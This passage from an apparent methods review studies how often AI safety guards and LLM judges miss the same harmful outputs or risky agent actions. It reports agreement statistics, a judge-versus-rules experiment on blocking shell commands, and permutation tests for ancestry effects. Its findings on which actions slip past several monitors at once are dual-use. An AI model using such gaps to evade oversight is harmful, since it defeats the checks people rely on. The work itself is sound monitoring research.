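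The study had no human harm labels for the responses, so it could not measure miss rates. The κ of 0.66 and the two flagging rates imply that Llama Guard and WildGuard both flagged about 12% of responses, that WildGuard alone flagged about 7.5%, and that Llama Guard alone flagged about 2%. Neither flagged the remaining 78%, which must contain some joint misses. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser read accurate answers that at least two of the three guards had passed, they found some that probably should have been classified as harmful, typically descriptions of historical events and nonviolent crimes, but they did not count how many there were.

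The same two guards agreed much more closely in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026), which tested whether compressing a chat model's working memory weakens its refusals. WildGuard labeled the responses and Llama Guard 3 checked the labels. They agreed on 93.0% of the responses (κ = 0.84).

The mix of flagged and unflagged items accounts for about two thirds of the difference between the κ values of 0.66 and 0.84. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the guards' raw agreement was about 90%, three points lower than in Xu and colleagues' sample. But the guards flagged fewer than a fifth of the responses, so two unrelated classifiers with the same flagging rates would agree on 72%. Xu and colleagues' figures imply a chance agreement of 56%, which fits a sample where about a third or two thirds of the responses were flagged. With 90% raw agreement on that sample,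 κ would have been 0.78.

Xu and colleagues also compared WildGuard with human labels and found κ = 0.86, so WildGuard agreed with Llama Guard about as well as it did with people. We would expect this if both guards were mostly right, but it doesn't show how often they were wrong on the same items.

### One pair on easy and hard items

In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared their judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with WildGuard to check whether the judge shared quirks with the other OpenAI models in their experiments. They considered WildGuard independent because it has a Mistral base. But models with different bases can still share a label source, and the comparison did not look at where WildGuard's training labels came from.

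The judge sorted each response into one of five levels. Wang and colleagues then used two definitions of unsafe, one that included only full compliance and one that also included partial compliance.

| Items | Only full compliance is unsafe | Partial compliance is also unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,175 responses to direct harmful requests | κ = 0.65 (98.3% agreement) | κ = 0.56 (97.3%) |
| 290 responses from multi-turn attacks | κ = 0.28 (62.1%) | κ = 0.53 (77.9%) |

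The chat models refused nearly all the direct requests, so most of the 98.3% agreement consists of refusals that both classifiers passed. The paper reports only 2 false positives from WildGuard in this set, which, together with the other figures, implies that the judge found about 37 cases of full compliance and WildGuard flagged about 19 of them. WildGuard passed roughly half of the responses the judge considered clearly harmful, even though their κ of 0.65 conventionally counts as substantial agreement.

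On the attack conversations, WildGuard flagged 59% of responses, while the judge found full compliance in 35% and at least partial compliance in 69%. People also find these levels hard to tell apart, and two human annotators agreed at κ = 0.56 on whether a response was full compliance. WildGuard agreed with human labels at 0.44 when partial compliance counted as unsafe, and the judge at 0.57. Because people disagree this much, some of the disagreement between the classifiers is probably not error by either one.

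### Explanations that appeal to shared training data

Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) make the clearest appeal to ancestry in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*. They took four toxicity and safety benchmarks, each with its own automatic classifier, and ran all four classifiers on the chat models' responses to every benchmark. Most of the resulting 24 κ values were below 0.2, but two stood out. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, a Longformer classifier and a classifier built on Llama 2 agreed at 0.384. On RealToxicityPrompts, Google's Perspective API and a RoBERTa-based hate-speech classifier agreed at 0.331. Gugg and colleagues suggest that this agreement probably reflects shared training data or similar architectures. They did not test this explanation, and their table gives reasons to doubt it.

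| Pair | Do-Not-Answer | HarmBench | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer and Llama 2 classifier | 0.185 | 0.384 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
| Perspective API and RoBERTa classifier | 0.118 | 0.119 | 0.331 | 0.080 |
| Longformer and RoBERTa classifier | 0.019 | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

Each pair's training data and architecture are the same on every benchmark, but κ for the top two pairs varies by a factor of four to six. Shared traits alone therefore cannot explain why these classifiers agree more on some benchmarks than on others.

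Architecture also explains the results poorly. Longformer extends RoBERTa, so the pair in the bottom row has the most closely related architectures, yet the two hardly agree.

A simpler explanation is that the classifiers detect different things. The Longformer model detects whether a response refuses the request, and the Llama 2 classifier detects whether a response carries it out. These tasks are nearly opposite, so the two models' labels should match. The Perspective API and the RoBERTa classifier both detect toxic language. Each of the two high values occurs on a benchmark made for one of the classifiers in the pair.

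Classifiers that answer different questions also flag responses at very different rates, which can keep κ near zero. If one classifier flags 90% of responses because they are not refusals, and another flags 1% because they contain insults, κ cannot exceed about 0.002, even if the first flags everything the second does. The Longformer classifier and the Perspective API had κ between 0.001 and 0.006 on all four benchmarks.

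Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026), in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, offer a different explanation for low agreement. They collected 15,822 responses from 18 chat models to 879 Bengali prompts about harmful acts, and labelled them with Claude Opus 4.7. When they ran two released guards on the same responses, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard agreed with the Claude judge at κ = 0.667, and Meta's Llama Guard 4 at 0.014. They attribute the gap to a threshold mismatch. Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.4% of responses, about the share that the judge considered strictly harmful, but the judge's broader definition also included partial compliance and covered 53.6%.

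A threshold mismatch can explain only part of the low κ of 0.014 between Llama Guard 4 and the judge. If all of Llama Guard 4's flags had been on responses the judge also flagged under the broader definition, κ would have been about 0.27. Instead, the flags were nearly unrelated to the judge's, which considered about 56% of Llama Guard 4's flagged responses unsafe, compared with 54% of all responses. Under the stricter definition, the two would have flagged almost equal shares, so a threshold mismatch could not explain a low κ.

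Llama Guard 4 may process Bengali poorly, or its policy may be a poor fit for these prompts, and the published figures are not enough to tell which. The judge is an imperfect standard too, since its agreement with the main human annotator was 0.666 and Claude Opus 4.7 also helped write 570 of the prompts.

### How far κ moves with the test set

Gathering the values shows how little they reveal about ancestry:

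| Pair | Developers and base models | Test items | κ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuard | Meta (Llama); Allen Institute (Mistral) | 6,920 responses to harmful questions, with and without documents | 0.66 | Indira Saravanan and Fraser |
| ShieldGemma with each of these two | Google (Gemma); as above | Same | 0.47, 0.48 | Indira Saravanan and Fraser |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuard | As above | Responses in a study of memory compression | 0.84 | Xu and colleagues |
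| WildGuard, GPT-5.2 judge | Allen Institute (Mistral); OpenAI | 1,175 responses to direct requests | 0.56–0.65 | Wang and colleagues |
| WildGuard, GPT-5.2 judge | As above | 290 responses from multi-turn attacks | 0.28–0.53 | Wang and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, Claude judge | OpenAI; Anthropic | 15,822 responses to Bengali prompts | 0.667 | Islam and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4, Claude judge | Meta; Anthropic | Same | 0.014 | Islam and colleagues |
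| Longformer and Llama 2 classifiers | Different architectures | Responses to four benchmarks | 0.07–0.38 | Gugg and colleagues |

Every pair in the table combines classifiers from different developers or with different architectures, and κ still ranges from 0.014 to 0.84. The table includes no sibling pairs, such as two sizes of one guard, so it cannot show whether siblings agree more than these pairs do.

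A sibling value from another paper would not be comparable either, because agreement between the same two classifiers varies with the test items. Agreement between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard differs by 0.18 between two test sets, and agreement between WildGuard and the GPT-5.2 judge differs by 0.37 between two sets of items with the same definition of harm. Even within one study, the Claude judge and gpt-oss-safeguard agreed at 0.667 on the whole Bengali set and 0.856 on the 833 responses from a single chat model, Claude Haiku 4.5. If one paper reported 0.80 for two siblings and another reported 0.60 for two unrelated classifiers, different test items alone could explain the gap. A claim about ancestry needs both pairs measured on the same items.

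### Judges from one vendor, several vendors and a different mechanism

Yang's experiment compares judges with others from the same vendor, with judges from other vendors, and with a set of text-matching rules, mostly on the same items. All the judges are general-purpose chat models, not guard models, and Yang lists other kinds of judge among the things still to test.

The items are 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as shell commands. Of these, 300 come from the benchmark that Yang's project used to tune the rules, 630 from a larger set that the project team wrote, and 189 from a collection on cloud systems and infrastructure, which the rules were not written to cover. The correct decision for 560 of the 1,119 actions was to block them. The four main judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. A fifth, from DeepSeek, judged only the last two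 sets, in which 431 actions should be blocked. Each judge could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a human for review. Yang calculated every result twice, once counting referrals as catches and once as misses.

| Measure | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Median φ, two judges (6 pairs) | 0.342 (range 0.146 to 0.604) | 0.430 (0.328 to 0.603) |
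| Median φ, rules and a judge (4 pairs) | 0.002 (−0.038 to 0.041) | 0.014 (−0.025 to 0.051) |
| Equivalent layers, two Claude judges | 1.21–1.32 | 1.22–1.32 |
| Equivalent layers, GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge | 1.40–1.57 | 1.34–1.44 |
| Equivalent layers, DeepSeek and another judge | 1.31–1.43 | 1.26–1.34 |
| Equivalent layers, rules and a judge | 1.80–2.13 | 1.86–2.09 |

Under both definitions of a miss, misses were significantly correlated in all six pairs of judges but in none of the four pairs that combined the rules with a judge. When referrals counted as misses, all four judges together were equivalent to 1.65 independent layers, fewer than the rules combined with any single judge.

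The gap between judge pairs and rule pairs remains after dividing φ by the highest value that the miss rates allow. When a referral counts as a catch, the median is 0.697 for judge pairs and 0.002 for rule pairs. When a referral counts as a miss, the medians are 0.501 and 0.018.

Choosing judges from different vendors helped much less. Pairs of GPT-5.5 and a Claude model look slightly more independent than pairs of Claude models. But GPT-5.5's verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the model version, date or temperature, and GPT-5.5 handled referrals differently from the other models, so vendor is only one possible reason for the difference. DeepSeek's verdicts have a complete record for each call. Its pairs measured 1.26–1.43 layers, within or just above the range for two Claude judges, and Yang reports no cross-vendor advantage for pairs with complete records.

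Even so, this is weak evidence that vendors make no difference. Only three pairs share a vendor, all from Anthropic, and DeepSeek's pairs rest on 431 actions rather than 560. The odds ratios weakly suggest a small vendor effect. With referrals counted as catches, they were 15, 23 and 48 for the three Claude pairs and 9, 28 and 28 for GPT-5.5 with each Claude judge. These ranges overlap, and a modest family effect could easily go undetected.

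The difference between kinds of mechanism is much larger, but it depends on the rules working reasonably well. On the cloud and infrastructure actions, the rules missed 52.9% of what they should have blocked. Yang also ran the rules and three Claude judges on 558 risky shell snippets from RedCode, another research team's benchmark, and every layer missed most of them. On RedCode, the rule pairs covered only 0.43 to 0.49 of the distance from the overlap floor to full independence, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own actions. The judge pairs covered 0.11 to 0.19, so the rule pairs were still closer to independence, but by a much smaller margin.

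On Yang's own actions, adding a different mechanism clearly helped. The three-judge stacks that included GPT-5.5 let through 19 to 25 of the 560 actions, counting referrals as misses. The rules caught 17 to 22 of these, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 6.

The rules and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms on 246 harmless actions and shared 6 of them (φ = 0.305), mostly on commands that look like data theft or probing. The other four judges each shared at most one false alarm with the rules. Six items are too few to support a general claim, but two classifiers can evidently miss different harmful actions and still flag some of the same harmless ones.

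### Five conclusions that depended on how referrals count

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human. The other judges referred 2, 12 and 17, and the rules referred 3. Counting a referral as a catch therefore favours GPT-5.5, and Yang found that switching to the other definition changed five conclusions:

| Quantity | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4%, the best of the judges | 9.8%, about average |
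| φ between GPT-5.5 and the Claude judges | 0.146–0.253 | At least 0.328 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Actions that GPT-5.5 added to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers, GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge | 1.40–1.57 | 1.34–1.44 |

In the bottom row, GPT-5.5's apparent cross-vendor advantage halves when a referral counts as a miss, so part of that advantage came from its tendency to refer actions. The effect was strongest on the 300 actions from the rules' own benchmark. On those actions, GPT-5.5's φ with each Claude judge was −0.03 when referrals counted as catches, as if the vendors had unrelated weaknesses. When referrals counted as misses, the same pairs came to 1.20–1.31 layers, close to the 1.17–1.23 for pairs of Claude judges.

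GPT-5.5's referrals stop an action only if a person reviews them before the action runs, so the correct definition depends on the operator. Guard models with a third label pose the same problem. For example, Qwen Guard's recall changes greatly depending on how the "controversial" label is counted. A comparison of guards by family should publish results under both definitions, especially if only some of the guards have a third label.

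### A model version that nobody requested

Ancestry comparisons also depend on knowing which model answered. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges and recorded which model served each call. In 50 of the 112 batches, it was Claude Opus 4.8. Twelve of these batches followed a refusal. In 36 of the 50, only the record of the served model showed the change.

The substitutions were unevenly spread across the three sets of actions. Of the actions that should have been blocked, Opus 4.8 judged 79% in the cloud and infrastructure set, 50% in the team's larger set and 32% in the rules' own benchmark. Differences between the sets could therefore be due to differences between model versions. Yang had planned to use only the batches that the majority version served, but this would have left just 279 of the 560 actions with a verdict from every layer, so Yang used all the batches for the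 main analysis and reported each version separately.

The φ between the rules and Opus stayed close to zero for both Opus versions, at 0.047 on the actions Opus 5 judged and −0.069 on those Opus 4.8 judged. Yang also reran all three Claude judges with fixed versions. With referrals counted as misses, φ was between 0.34 and 0.58 for the pairs of judges and between −0.047 and 0.041 for the rule pairs, almost the same as before.

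Individual miss rates were far less stable. With referrals counted as catches, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 actions and the pinned Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. In an older collection that Yang recorded as Sonnet 4.6, the model missed 38. Runs of nominally the same model can therefore differ substantially when the surrounding instructions or batch size change.

In a study of released guards, the risk of testing a different model than expected lies mainly in hosted services. Yang requested "deepseek-chat", which turned out to be served by DeepSeek V4 Flash. With an open guard, the researcher can avoid this error by downloading one file and recording its exact version.

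### What remains after difficulty

To estimate how much of the judges' overlap came from hard items, Yang scored each action by how many of the layers outside the pair missed it. The share of the excess joint misses that difficulty could explain depended on which layers supplied the score:

| Source of the difficulty score | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
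| The other two judges and the rules | 31.8% | 48.1% |

Adding the rules lowers the share because their misses are weak predictors of which actions are hard for a language model. Yang concluded that the data are not enough to determine the share.

The score also uses judges from the pair's own family. For Haiku and Opus, it comes from GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, so any weak spots that Claude models share will partly count as difficulty. Excluding all Claude models would leave only GPT-5.5 among the main judges.

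Yang also tested whether disguised commands fool several judges at once. Yang marked 65 of the 560 actions as containing an encoded or indirect command, and a broader set of 126 that also included commands run remotely or through a wrapper. At a given difficulty, the marked actions got past both judges in a pair less often than the other actions did, the opposite of what this mechanism predicts. For the smaller set, each pair had at most three joint misses, so the result is weak evidence against the mechanism.

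None of the four rule pairs passed Yang's equivalence test. Three had little chance of passing, because their 90% intervals would have been wider than the allowed range even if the odds ratio had been exactly 1. Only the pair of the rules and Sonnet had enough data. With referrals counted as misses, its interval of 0.51 to 1.59 lay inside the allowed range of 0.50 to 2.00, and it passed on its own (p = 0.046) but not after correction for testing four pairs (p = 0.184). Yang also wrote down the test's limits after seeing results from an earlier set of judges, so the test was only partly blind.

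### What existing data could show about guard pairs

Published recall figures set bounds on how much two guards' misses overlap. Two guards with miss rates p₁ and p₂ must both miss at least a fraction p₁ + p₂ − 1 of the harmful items. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, Llama Guard missed 88% of the profanity items and ShieldGemma missed 86%. If both returned a verdict on every item, they jointly missed between 74% and 86% of them, and ShieldGemma missed at least 84% of what Llama Guard missed. This overlap probably comes from their policies.

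The bound is useless for good guards. Two that each miss 16% could share anything from none to all of their misses.

Measuring the exact overlap in errors would take little extra work. Harsh and colleagues tested 14 guards, which make 91 pairs, and the guards' verdicts would be enough to tabulate the joint misses for each pair. Anyone can already use Hu's released verdicts to calculate the overlap for six pairs of guards and for 24 pairs of a guard and a general model. Hu's roughly 700 harmful items could reveal strong dependence between two guards, but not a weak correlation. A handful of pairs would also be too few to separate the effect of family from differences in policy and accuracy.

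## Regressing error overlap on ancestry across many models

Hu's four guards make only six pairs. With dozens of models, a researcher can estimate the effects of family, accuracy and size together by regression. Each row of the data is one pair of models. The outcome is the pair's error overlap, and the predictors are facts that might explain it, such as whether the two models share a base model or a developer, how far apart they are in size, and how accurate each one is. A typical equation is

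overlap = b₀ + b₁ (same base) + b₂ (same developer) + b₃ (size gap) + b₄ (accuracy 1) + b₅ (accuracy 2) + b₆ (accuracy 1 × accuracy 2) + error.

The two ancestry predictors are 1 for pairs that share the feature and 0 for the rest. The coefficient b₁ is the extra overlap of pairs with the same base, compared with pairs that differ in base but match on every other predictor. The product term allows overlap to rise faster when both models are accurate than when only one is.

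Nobody appears to have published such a regression for safety classifiers. The best evidence comes from general language models.

### Results on three datasets

Kim and colleagues ran the regression on three sets of models. The largest was 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard of open models, which had all answered the same 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. The second was 71 models from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, with 14,042 four-option questions. For both sets, the outcome was how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For the smallest set, Kim and colleagues asked 20 models to rate how well 60 resumes fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand. The outcome was the correlation between two models' rating errors, where an error is the model's rating minus the human one.

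| | Hugging Face | Helm | Resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Pairs | 60,726 | 2,485 | 190 |
| Intercept | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (p = 0.09) |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | not in the data | not in the data |
| Accuracy of each model | +0.014, +0.013 | +0.055, +0.054 | +0.015, +0.028 |
| Product of the accuracies | +0.023 | +0.026 | +0.043 |
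| Share of variance explained | 34% | 61% | 42% |

The intercept is the expected overlap for two models of average accuracy that share neither company nor architecture. On the Hugging Face data, such a pair gives the same answer to 39.8% of the questions that both get wrong, compared with 12.7% if models picked wrong answers at random. The figure rises to 46.4% for pairs that share a company, 47.4% for pairs that share an architecture, and 54.0% for pairs that share both. Overlap also rises by about 2 points for each standard deviation decrease in the size gap between the two models.

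Kim and colleagues standardized accuracy, so its coefficients give the change in error overlap per standard deviation. Two unrelated Hugging Face models that are both two standard deviations above average in accuracy have an expected overlap of 54.3%, about the same as two models of average accuracy that share a company and architecture. On Helm, raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation adds 13.6 points to the expected overlap, six times the effect of a shared company.

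The company effects on the two smaller datasets come from a few companies. According to the published list of Helm models, only 228 of the 2,485 pairs share a company, and 111 of those are pairs of Google models or Meta models. In the resume data, 21 of the 36 same-company pairs are Llama models. The resume regression is also noisy. Kim and colleagues randomly ordered the two models in each pair, so both accuracy coefficients estimate the same quantity, but one is almost twice the other.

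The intercept for resumes is probably too high. Both models in a pair are scored against the same human rating, so an unusual rating pushes their errors in the same direction and makes the models look more alike than they are. Wrong labels in a safety test set have the same effect.

### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues studied the effect of accuracy with a different design. They used 130 models from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, with 11,828 MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subjects and 23 tasks from Big Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five accuracy bands. For each model, they averaged CAPA, the similarity measure that allows for chance and confidence, over other developers' models in the same band.

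Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, in every MMLU-Pro subject and in most Big Bench Hard tasks. Excluding pairs from the same developer rules out a shared developer as the explanation, but not shared training data.

Goel and colleagues tested three possible explanations for the trend, including question difficulty and instruction tuning. Grouping the questions by the share of models that answered them correctly made little difference, though similarity was slightly higher on the hardest questions. They concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder, but their difficulty score came from the same models whose similarity they were measuring. The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models (those that developers train further to follow users' requests) than among base models. They suggest that developers may have used similar instruction datasets. The public safety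 datasets that many guards share could have the same effect.

The test of architecture used Falcon3 Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model that replaces the usual transformer design, and a Falcon3 transformer of the same size from the same developer. Goel and colleagues compared both with Llama and Mistral transformers of similar accuracy:

| Pair | CAPA, base versions | CAPA, instruction-tuned versions |
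|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama or Mistral | 0.017, 0.011 | 0.067, 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama or Mistral | 0.042, 0.024 | 0.173, 0.158 |

Among base models, the two from the same developer were the most alike. After instruction tuning, transformers from different developers were more alike than the two Falcon models were. With so few pairs, this is only weak evidence that tuning can affect similarity more than model family does, but a study of guards should account for the possibility because all guards are tuned.

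Some of the extra similarity between accurate models may come from faulty answer keys, which distort overlap most when models make few real errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro and found seven questions on which at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. Six of the seven had a wrong official answer or more than one correct option. Bradley considers such questions exceptional.

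### Which results carry over to safety labels

The main outcome in the Hugging Face and Helm regressions is always 100% for classifiers with only two labels. Kim and colleagues also ran both regressions with another outcome, the rate at which two models agree on questions that at least one of them got wrong. Two models can agree on such a question only if both are wrong, so on harmful items this outcome is the number of joint misses divided by the number of items either classifier missed. For A and B in the running example, it is 60 / 190 = 0.32.

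With this outcome, the Hugging Face intercept is 0.238, a shared company adds 0.079 and a shared architecture adds 0.077. Each raises the baseline by about a third, compared with less than a fifth in the main regression. The separate accuracy terms are close to zero, but their product has a coefficient of 0.023. On Helm, the intercept is 0.240 and a shared company adds 0.026. The ancestry effects therefore do not depend on counting only the questions that both models got wrong. But the models could still choose among up to nine wrong answers, so these coefficients don't indicate how large the effects would be in a regression on guards.

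This outcome also rises with the miss rate even when errors are independent. Two classifiers that each miss 10% of harmful items would then have an overlap of 0.05, and two that each miss 30% would have 0.18. A regression on guards therefore needs the miss rates as predictors, or an outcome that adjusts for them, such as the log odds ratio. It also needs a predictor for whether the two guards' policies cover the same harms, which has no equivalent in a multiple-choice exam.

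Goel and colleagues found that error consistency, which ignores which wrong answer a model gives, also rose with accuracy. So as models improve, they tend to fail on the same questions as well as choose the same wrong options. It is still unknown whether more accurate guards share more of their misses, because knowledge exams are very different from harmful prompts.

Another of their experiments is closer to safety classification. They converted 15 language tasks to two-way choices and measured the similarity of 12 pairs of one small and one larger model. Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs on the same task. In three pairs, both models came from the same developer, so a strong family effect would probably have been visible. The evidence is still weak because they did not test for a family effect, and they fine-tuned the small model on each task but only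 fitted a simple classifier on top of the larger one.

### Pairs that share a model are not independent

The Hugging Face regression has 60,726 rows but only 349 models, each of which appears in 348 rows. Ordinary standard errors treat the rows as independent, but an oddity in one model affects all 348 of its rows. If half of the variation in overlap between pairs came from the peculiarities of individual models, the true standard error of the average overlap would be about 13 times the ordinary one.

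Dependence between pairs that share a model affects accuracy coefficients most, because accuracy belongs to a model and not to a pair. Ancestry coefficients are affected less, since an unusual model tends to have higher or lower overlap with related and unrelated models alike, and much of its effect cancels out when a researcher compares related with unrelated pairs. But if guards 1, 2 and 3 happen to share a quirk, all three pairs overlap more, and the regression counts one coincidence as three pieces of evidence about ancestry.

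A permutation test avoids both problems by treating the guard, and not the pair, as the unit:

1. Calculate the average overlap of sibling pairs minus the average overlap of all other pairs.
2. Shuffle the family labels among the guards, keeping the family sizes and every pair's overlap as they are.
3. Recalculate the difference.
4. Repeat for every possible grouping, or for several thousand random ones if there are too many.
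5. The p-value is the share of groupings, including the real one, with a difference at least as large as the real one.

Suppose six guards come from two families of three, giving 6 sibling pairs and 9 cross-family pairs. Sibling pairs have an average φ of 0.50 and cross-family pairs 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group. A t-test on the 15 pairs gives a p-value below 0.0001. A permutation test instead compares the real families with every other way of splitting the guards into two groups of three. There are 20 ways to choose three guards out of six, but swapping the two family names changes nothing, so only 10 groupings are distinct. Even if the real grouping produces the largest difference, the p-value is 1/10 = 0.10, so this test cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05 with six guards.

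| Guards | Families | Pairs | Sibling pairs | Distinct groupings | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One of two, two of one | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 6 | Two of three | 15 | 6 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 8 | Two of four | 28 | 12 | 35 | 0.03 |
| 8 | Four of two | 28 | 4 | 105 | 0.01 |
| 9 | Three of three | 36 | 9 | 280 | 0.004 |
| 12 | Four of three | 66 | 12 | 15,400 | 0.00006 |

The two rows with eight guards show that adding families is better than enlarging them. Twelve guards in four families of three are enough for a clear result if the effect is strong, and that many guards are available to download. This design can produce a small p-value, but only if the real grouping stands out from the other possible groupings.

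Shuffling labels assumes that the guards would be interchangeable if ancestry had no effect. If one family contains three accurate guards and another three poor ones, siblings' errors will overlap more because their accuracy is similar, and this will appear in the test as an effect of family. The researcher can shuffle only among guards of similar accuracy, though this leaves fewer possible groupings.

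Two related methods handle more complicated ancestry. The Mantel test, which biologists use to compare tables of distances, uses two square tables with one row and one column per guard. One holds the error overlap for each pair of guards, and the other holds the pair's ancestry, which can be a distance instead of a yes or no. The researcher correlates the two tables, then repeatedly shuffles the order of the guards in one of them, moving each guard's row and column together, and recalculates the correlation. With yes/no families, this is the same as shuffling the labels. The quadratic assignment procedure (QAP), from research on social networks, does the same with a regression, which can include accuracy and size as predictors. A better version of QAP shuffles only the part of the ancestry table that the other predictors can't explain, because shuffling the whole table also breaks any link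 between ancestry and accuracy.

Dyadic standard errors leave the coefficients unchanged but allow the regression errors of any two rows to be correlated if the rows share a model. They need no shuffling and work well for large, uneven collections such as a leaderboard. They rely on a large-sample approximation, so with a dozen guards they can be too small, and a permutation test is safer.

Kim and colleagues report ordinary standard errors and describe no correction for the same model appearing in many pairs. Their architecture effect is 102 standard errors from zero, so it would probably remain significant after any reasonable correction. The company effect on Helm is less than 5 standard errors from zero and might not. Goel and colleagues plotted one average per model instead of one point per pair, which removes most of the repetition, although the averages still have partner models in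 common.

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tested whether lineage predicts similar next-word predictions, rather than shared errors. It gave 32 open models 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of France is", and measured how much two models' 20 most likely next words overlapped. In a permutation test that shuffled the models' lineage labels 10,000 times, the real gap between related and unrelated pairs was about ten standard deviations above the average shuffled gap (p < 0.0001). In a regression that also included the gaps in capability and size, belonging to the same lineage group added 0.103 to the similarity (z = 6.5). The regression used two-way clustered standard errors, which adjust for correlation between rows that share a first model or share a second model. Depending on how the pairs are ordered, this can miss correlation between rows where the same model comes first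 in one and second in the other, which dyadic standard errors would cover.

### How to code ancestry

The simplest coding has one yes/no column for each form of ancestry a pair of classifiers can share, such as the same base checkpoint, developer, label source, training dataset or written policy. A regression can separate the effects of two forms only if some pairs share one but not the other. If the pairs with the same base are exactly the pairs with the same developer, the data cannot show which of the two matters, however many pairs there are. The researcher should count the pairs that share both, only one, and neither before fitting the regression.

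A column may also not measure what its name suggests. In the Hugging Face data, architecture is the name of the software class that loads the model. Meta's Llama models, TII's Falcon3 transformers and DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter chat model are all in the class LlamaForCausalLM, though three companies trained them separately. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium is in the class Phi3ForCausalLM, but two other developers' models with Phi-3-medium in their names are in the Mistral class. So "same architecture" includes some pairs with unrelated weights and leaves out some that probably share a base. Both errors tend to shrink the coefficient, so the effect of sharing weights may be larger than 0.076.

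The company column appears to be based on the uploader's name, so a hobbyist's fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-72B would count as coming from a different company than the original. This helps the regression by creating pairs with the same base but different developers. It also means that the company effect mostly reflects the tuning and data selection habits that one uploader applies to several models.

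A finer coding measures distance on a family tree. ThinkGuard is one step from its parent, Llama Guard 3, and two guards that separate teams fine-tuned from one base are two steps apart. The researcher then needs a rule for converting steps into closeness, such as halving closeness with each step and giving unconnected guards zero. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) maps the ancestry of 2,934 Hugging Face models using the tags in which uploaders name the parent model. Some developers merge the weights of several models, so a model can have more than one parent and the result is a network rather than a tree. The paper lists as a limitation that its method counts every link equally, however much the child model changed.

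Models can share ancestry through training data as well as weights. Wu and colleagues found that models trained on identical data without shared weights had an average similarity of 0.35, after correcting for shared vocabulary. Fine-tuned models and their documented bases averaged 0.33, and pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.17. Each of the two related groups had only three pairs. But models with the same training data were similar even when they came from different organizations and had different architectures. A tree of fine-tuning steps would place those pairs infinitely far apart.

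Pairs with unknown ancestry need their own category. If 3 of 12 guards have undisclosed training data, 30 of the 66 pairs are unknown, because every pair that includes one of those guards is unknown. Suppose the other nine guards form three families of three, and 10 of the 30 unknown pairs are in fact related. If related pairs have an average φ of 0.50 and unrelated pairs 0.30, coding all 30 unknown pairs as unrelated reduces the apparent family effect from 0.20 to 0.165. The researcher can report the result three ways: without the unknown pairs, with all of them coded as unrelated, and with all of them coded as related. If the conclusion changes, it depends on information that the developers have not published.

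### Recovering undisclosed ancestry from outputs

Researchers can sometimes infer ancestry from how a model behaves. On Helm, the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 vision model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 text model gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong, which fits their known relationship. Kim and colleagues found 99.87% agreement between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no stated relationship. Both models were wrong on about 3,100 of the 14,042 questions (22%), so they gave different wrong answers to only about four. Two separately trained models would be very unlikely to do that. The regression still counts them as coming from different companies, because the public record lists them that way.

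Bradley tried to recover whole families of models by calculating how far each pair of the 37 models agreed on wrong answers beyond chance, then grouping the models by these scores. Anthropic's models formed one cluster, and most of the Llama models formed two neighbouring ones. But Llama 3 70B Instruct looked unlike every other model, including its base model and its successor. Another clustering method gave less distinct groups, and Bradley advises reading the clusters only qualitatively. The scores also grow with the number of questions that both models get wrong, so pairs of weak models can look more closely related than they are.

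Using such clusters to predict error overlap is circular. Suppose 12 guards share no ancestry, and the φ values of their 66 pairs vary by chance around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a researcher labels the 12 pairs with the highest φ as relatives, their mean φ will be about 0.09 higher than that of the other pairs. This difference is not evidence about ancestry, because the overlap determined the labels. Inferring families from half of the test items and measuring overlap on the other half removes the effect of chance. Any remaining difference would show only that guards that err together on some items also err together on others, which hard items or similar policies could explain.

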